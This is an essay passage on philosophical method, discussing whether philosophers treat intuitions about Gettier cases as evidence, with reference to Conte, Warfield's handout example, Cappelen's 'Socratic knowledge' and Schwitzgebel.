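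In *Political Philosophy Without Intuitions?*, Sebastian Conte discusses what Jennifer Nado calls the "argument from argumentation", which says that since philosophers argue for their claims about cases, they don't treat intuitions about those cases as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Conte replies that much reasoning about cases is inference to the best explanation. On this reading, a theory has to explain the verdict that Smith doesn't know, and Gettier's remark about the coins may explain *why* he doesn't know without being the main reason to believe that he doesn't. Similarly, a doctor may explain a patient's rash by saying he has measles, but she believes he has a rash because she can see it.

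We can tell these roles apart by asking what happens when the explanation fails. Gettier's reason suggests the general principle that nobody knows a claim if she is unaware of what makes it true and has inferred it from a false belief. Ted Warfield described a speaker who counts 53 people in a room of 52 and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. The speaker seems to know this, although he relied on a false number and is unaware of the true one. Philosophers who accept this verdict give up the principle, but they still don't think that Smith knows. So their confidence about Smith doesn't seem to come from the principle, and Conte's account fits this well.

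### Where the arguments get their premises

Cappelen can say that the verdict about Smith comes from other things we know. Most people know that more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, though they have never wondered about it. Cappelen thinks we have a great deal of similar unspoken knowledge about names, blame and who knows what. His example is Kripke's remark that someone who can say only that Feynman is a physicist can still use the name to refer to him. We have heard people use names this way many times, so we can recognise that Kripke is right and even give reasons, such as that we would blame the person for saying false things about Feynman. Following Weatherson, Cappelen calls this *Socratic knowledge*.

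This is plausible for names. Irikefe (2022) finds a similar idea in Williamson, Cappelen and Deutsch, that we judge philosophical cases on the same basis as everyday ones. But this idea doesn't specify the basis. If experience has taught us who counts as knowing, the verdict about Smith has empirical support, as Kornblith thinks. If we bring only a habit of classifying people to the case, Goldman can say that this habit reveals our concept. Calling what we bring Socratic *knowledge* also assumes that it is true, which is what someone who doubts the verdict wants Cappelen to show.

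The same question arises for explicit arguments. If a philosopher supports her verdict with a principle, we can ask why she accepts the principle and, if she argues for it, why she accepts the premises. In *intuitions philosophy and experiment* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel counts as intuition any judgement that doesn't come from explicit conscious reasoning, and concludes that philosophy, like all thinking, depends on it. He is clearly right on that definition, but this doesn't make intuition a source of a priori justification, since some of those judgements may rest on memory or training. Cappelen's denial therefore moves the dispute to the premises and rules of inference that philosophers accept without further argument.

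The denial can still affect how philosophers work. Someone who thinks she has intuited that Smith doesn't know may stop there. If she looks for the reasons behind her verdict, she may find that she was comparing the case with others, and her critics can then ask whether the cases are alike. Her reasons may also make it less important how many people share her first reaction, but only if she has better grounds for them than for the verdict. The principle about false beliefs didn't meet that condition, since the example of the speaker with the handouts was enough to refute it.
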